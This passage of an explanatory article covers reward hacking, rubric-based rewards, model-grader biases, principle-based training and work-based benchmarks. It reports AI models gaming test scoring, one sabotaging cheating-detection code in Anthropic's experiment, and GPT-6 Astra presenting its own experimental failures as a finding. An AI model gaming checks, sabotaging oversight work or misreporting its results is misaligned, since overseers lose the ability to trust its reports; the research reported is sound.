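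That figure does not measure how often GPT-5 cheats on ordinary tasks, because an honest model always fails on this test. METR's records of OpenAI's o3, also from 2025, are closer to normal use. METR found that o3 had gamed the scoring in 30.4% of runs on one set of research-engineering tasks, but in only 0.7% of runs on a larger and more varied set of software tasks. One difference METR pointed to is that the model could usually see exactly how its work would be scored in the first set. In 2026 experiments, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that newer models still take shortcuts.

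Even a low rate of gaming tests matters more as tasks get harder. Suppose a model games the tests on 10% of the tasks it can't solve. If it can solve 40% of the tasks, it gets credit for another 6% by gaming, so about one in eight rewarded runs reinforces gaming. If it can solve only 5%, it gets credit for another 9.5% by gaming, and about two-thirds of the rewarded runs reinforce it.

Learning to game tests can also make a model behave worse elsewhere. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers gave a model documents that described ways of gaming rewards, then trained it on real programming exercises from Claude's training that they knew could be gamed. When the model began to game the exercises, its behaviour also worsened on unrelated tests. When asked to help with code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to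 sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still often misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that gaming the exercises was acceptable worked better. It still gamed them, but its misbehaviour on other tasks fell by 75–90%. The reward was the same with or without this instruction, so it can't explain the difference by itself. The researchers think that a model which games a task against its instructions also learns to behave like the kind of character that would do so.

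The documents and the choice of exercises made gaming much more likely than in normal training, so these percentages are not estimates for released models. But the exercises were real, and the experiment gives developers a reason to fix a faulty test even when cheating on it does no harm.

### A marking scheme for each question

Most questions have no answer that a program can check, yet people can often agree on what a good reply should contain. A *rubric* lists these criteria for one question, and a second language model decides which of them an answer meets. The simplest reward is the weighted share:

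reward = weights of the criteria met / weights of all the criteria

For a question about a parent whose arm has suddenly gone weak, a rubric might give 5 points for advising an emergency call, 2 for asking when the weakness began and 1 for plain language. An answer that gives the emergency advice in plain language scores 6/8 = 0.75. One that asks when the weakness began, also in plain language, but suggests waiting until morning scores 3/8, or about 0.38. A reward model might have scored the second answer higher for its reassuring tone. But the first answer would still get 0.75 if it also recommended a dangerous dose of some drug, because the rubric has no item about drugs.

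Anisha Gunjal and colleagues tested this kind of reward in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). A language model used reference answers to write rubrics for medical and science questions, and the researchers trained a small model on the resulting rewards. They compared it with a model trained on overall scores from a grader that had no rubric. The rubrics produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

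The second result is smaller but more convincing. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice, so its scores don't depend on a grader's judgment. HealthBench also uses a model to mark answers against rubrics, although doctors wrote those rubrics. A model trained to satisfy one such grader may have partly learned what these graders score highly.

The best results came from showing the grader the whole rubric and having it give one overall score without a fixed formula. The grader can then account for a dangerous dose recommended in an answer that otherwise gives good advice, but the reward depends more on the grader's judgment.

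Model graders have known weaknesses. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's choices between two answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when they swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4's verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. Two weaker models usually preferred an answer padded with repetition to the original. Graders have improved since then, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that recent models still preferred their own output to better work by people.

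Random grading errors would mostly average out over a long training run, but when a grader consistently favors padded answers, the language model can learn to pad. Splitting the grade into narrow criteria helps when each one is easy to verify, such as whether an answer advises an emergency call. It helps much less with criteria like "explains the risks clearly", which still depend on the grader's opinion.

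### Can a few principles replace the separate measures?

Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of work, and any rubric can miss something. A developer might instead write a few broad principles and let a capable model work out what they require. Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A language model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle, and its choices are used to train a reward model in place of human choices.

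In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic later tried reducing the principles to one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They report that large models learned to avoid a range of harmful behaviour from that principle alone. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards broad principles. The 29 October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision removes most of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and models should adapt their style to what people prefer.

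The main argument for the change is that no list of instructions covers everything. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* aims for models to show "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", and an agent that works alone for hours will meet many of these. Detailed rules can also become unnecessary. The Spec once advised models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, but by March 2026 they were learning to do this through reinforcement learning anyway, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

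OpenAI also made much of the case against relying on principles alone in that earlier article. It argued that in mathematics, intelligence can often replace detailed rules because there is an objective test of success. But a more intelligent model still can't deduce how much risk a user should be free to take, because informed people disagree about it. OpenAI wrote that "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, outsiders would also have nothing specific to dispute, and they couldn't tell whether a surprising refusal was a mistake or followed a policy.

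The writer Zvi Mowshowitz raises a related objection to the revision in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He thinks few people would disagree with the five values but points out that they often conflict. He also thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

In one of the Spec's examples, a user wants to send an angry email that they might later regret. The Spec says the model should raise that possibility when appropriate and leave the decision to the user. Suppose one answer simply writes the email, a second writes it and adds a sentence about the possible regret, and a third tones the email down without telling the user. The Spec clearly rules out the third. Whether the second is better than the first depends on the email and the user, and two careful graders could disagree. Training still needs a number for each answer,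 so a person or a model has to decide how much the warning should affect the score.

OpenAI's revision keeps specific rules, including firm safety boundaries and a chain of command for settling conflicts between instructions, and Mowshowitz considers it similar to the old Spec in philosophy and practice. In March the company released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, so it still measures behaviour piece by piece. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. OpenAI says it is exploring new ways of teaching the values but has not yet published results.

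On present evidence, broad principles are useful for filling the gaps between rules and for telling graders what to look for. Developers still need separate measures to check a grader's reading of the principles, because a model trained on principles learns from that reading.

### Two models with the same benchmark score

Developers and researchers also need to measure finished models. They usually use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that a program can mostly mark. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the autumn of 2026, it also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. People marked the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

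The first round, in October, tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For the two leading models, benchmark scores agreed fairly well with results on the work tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and each met 65% of the criteria on the work tasks.

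In November, Hong reported on their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The two again scored about the same on the index, but on Epoch's work Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%. Neither met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three general reasons why benchmarks can mislead. Many are designed to compare new models with older ones, not with people. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on them.

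In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check might have missed the mistake and confirmed only that the experiment ran and the report contained its results, whereas a researcher who read the report would have sent it back.

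Scores from hand marking are also a proxy. An average of 65% could mean that a model meets 13 of 20 criteria on each of ten tasks, so that every task has to be redone or repaired. It could also mean that the model does six tasks perfectly and almost nothing on the other four, so that someone could hand those six over to it. Epoch's results are of the first kind, partly because Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch has now partly automated that step.

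The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects on which human judges rate an agent's work at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began.

The 17-point gap between Fable and Astra comes from one organisation and a small collection of tasks. In a set of 11 tasks, changing two from complete failure to complete success would raise the average by 18 points. Other work-based tests rank the models differently. GDPx has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. A law firm or software company using GDPx to choose a model would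 do better to look at the results for its own field than at the overall ranking.
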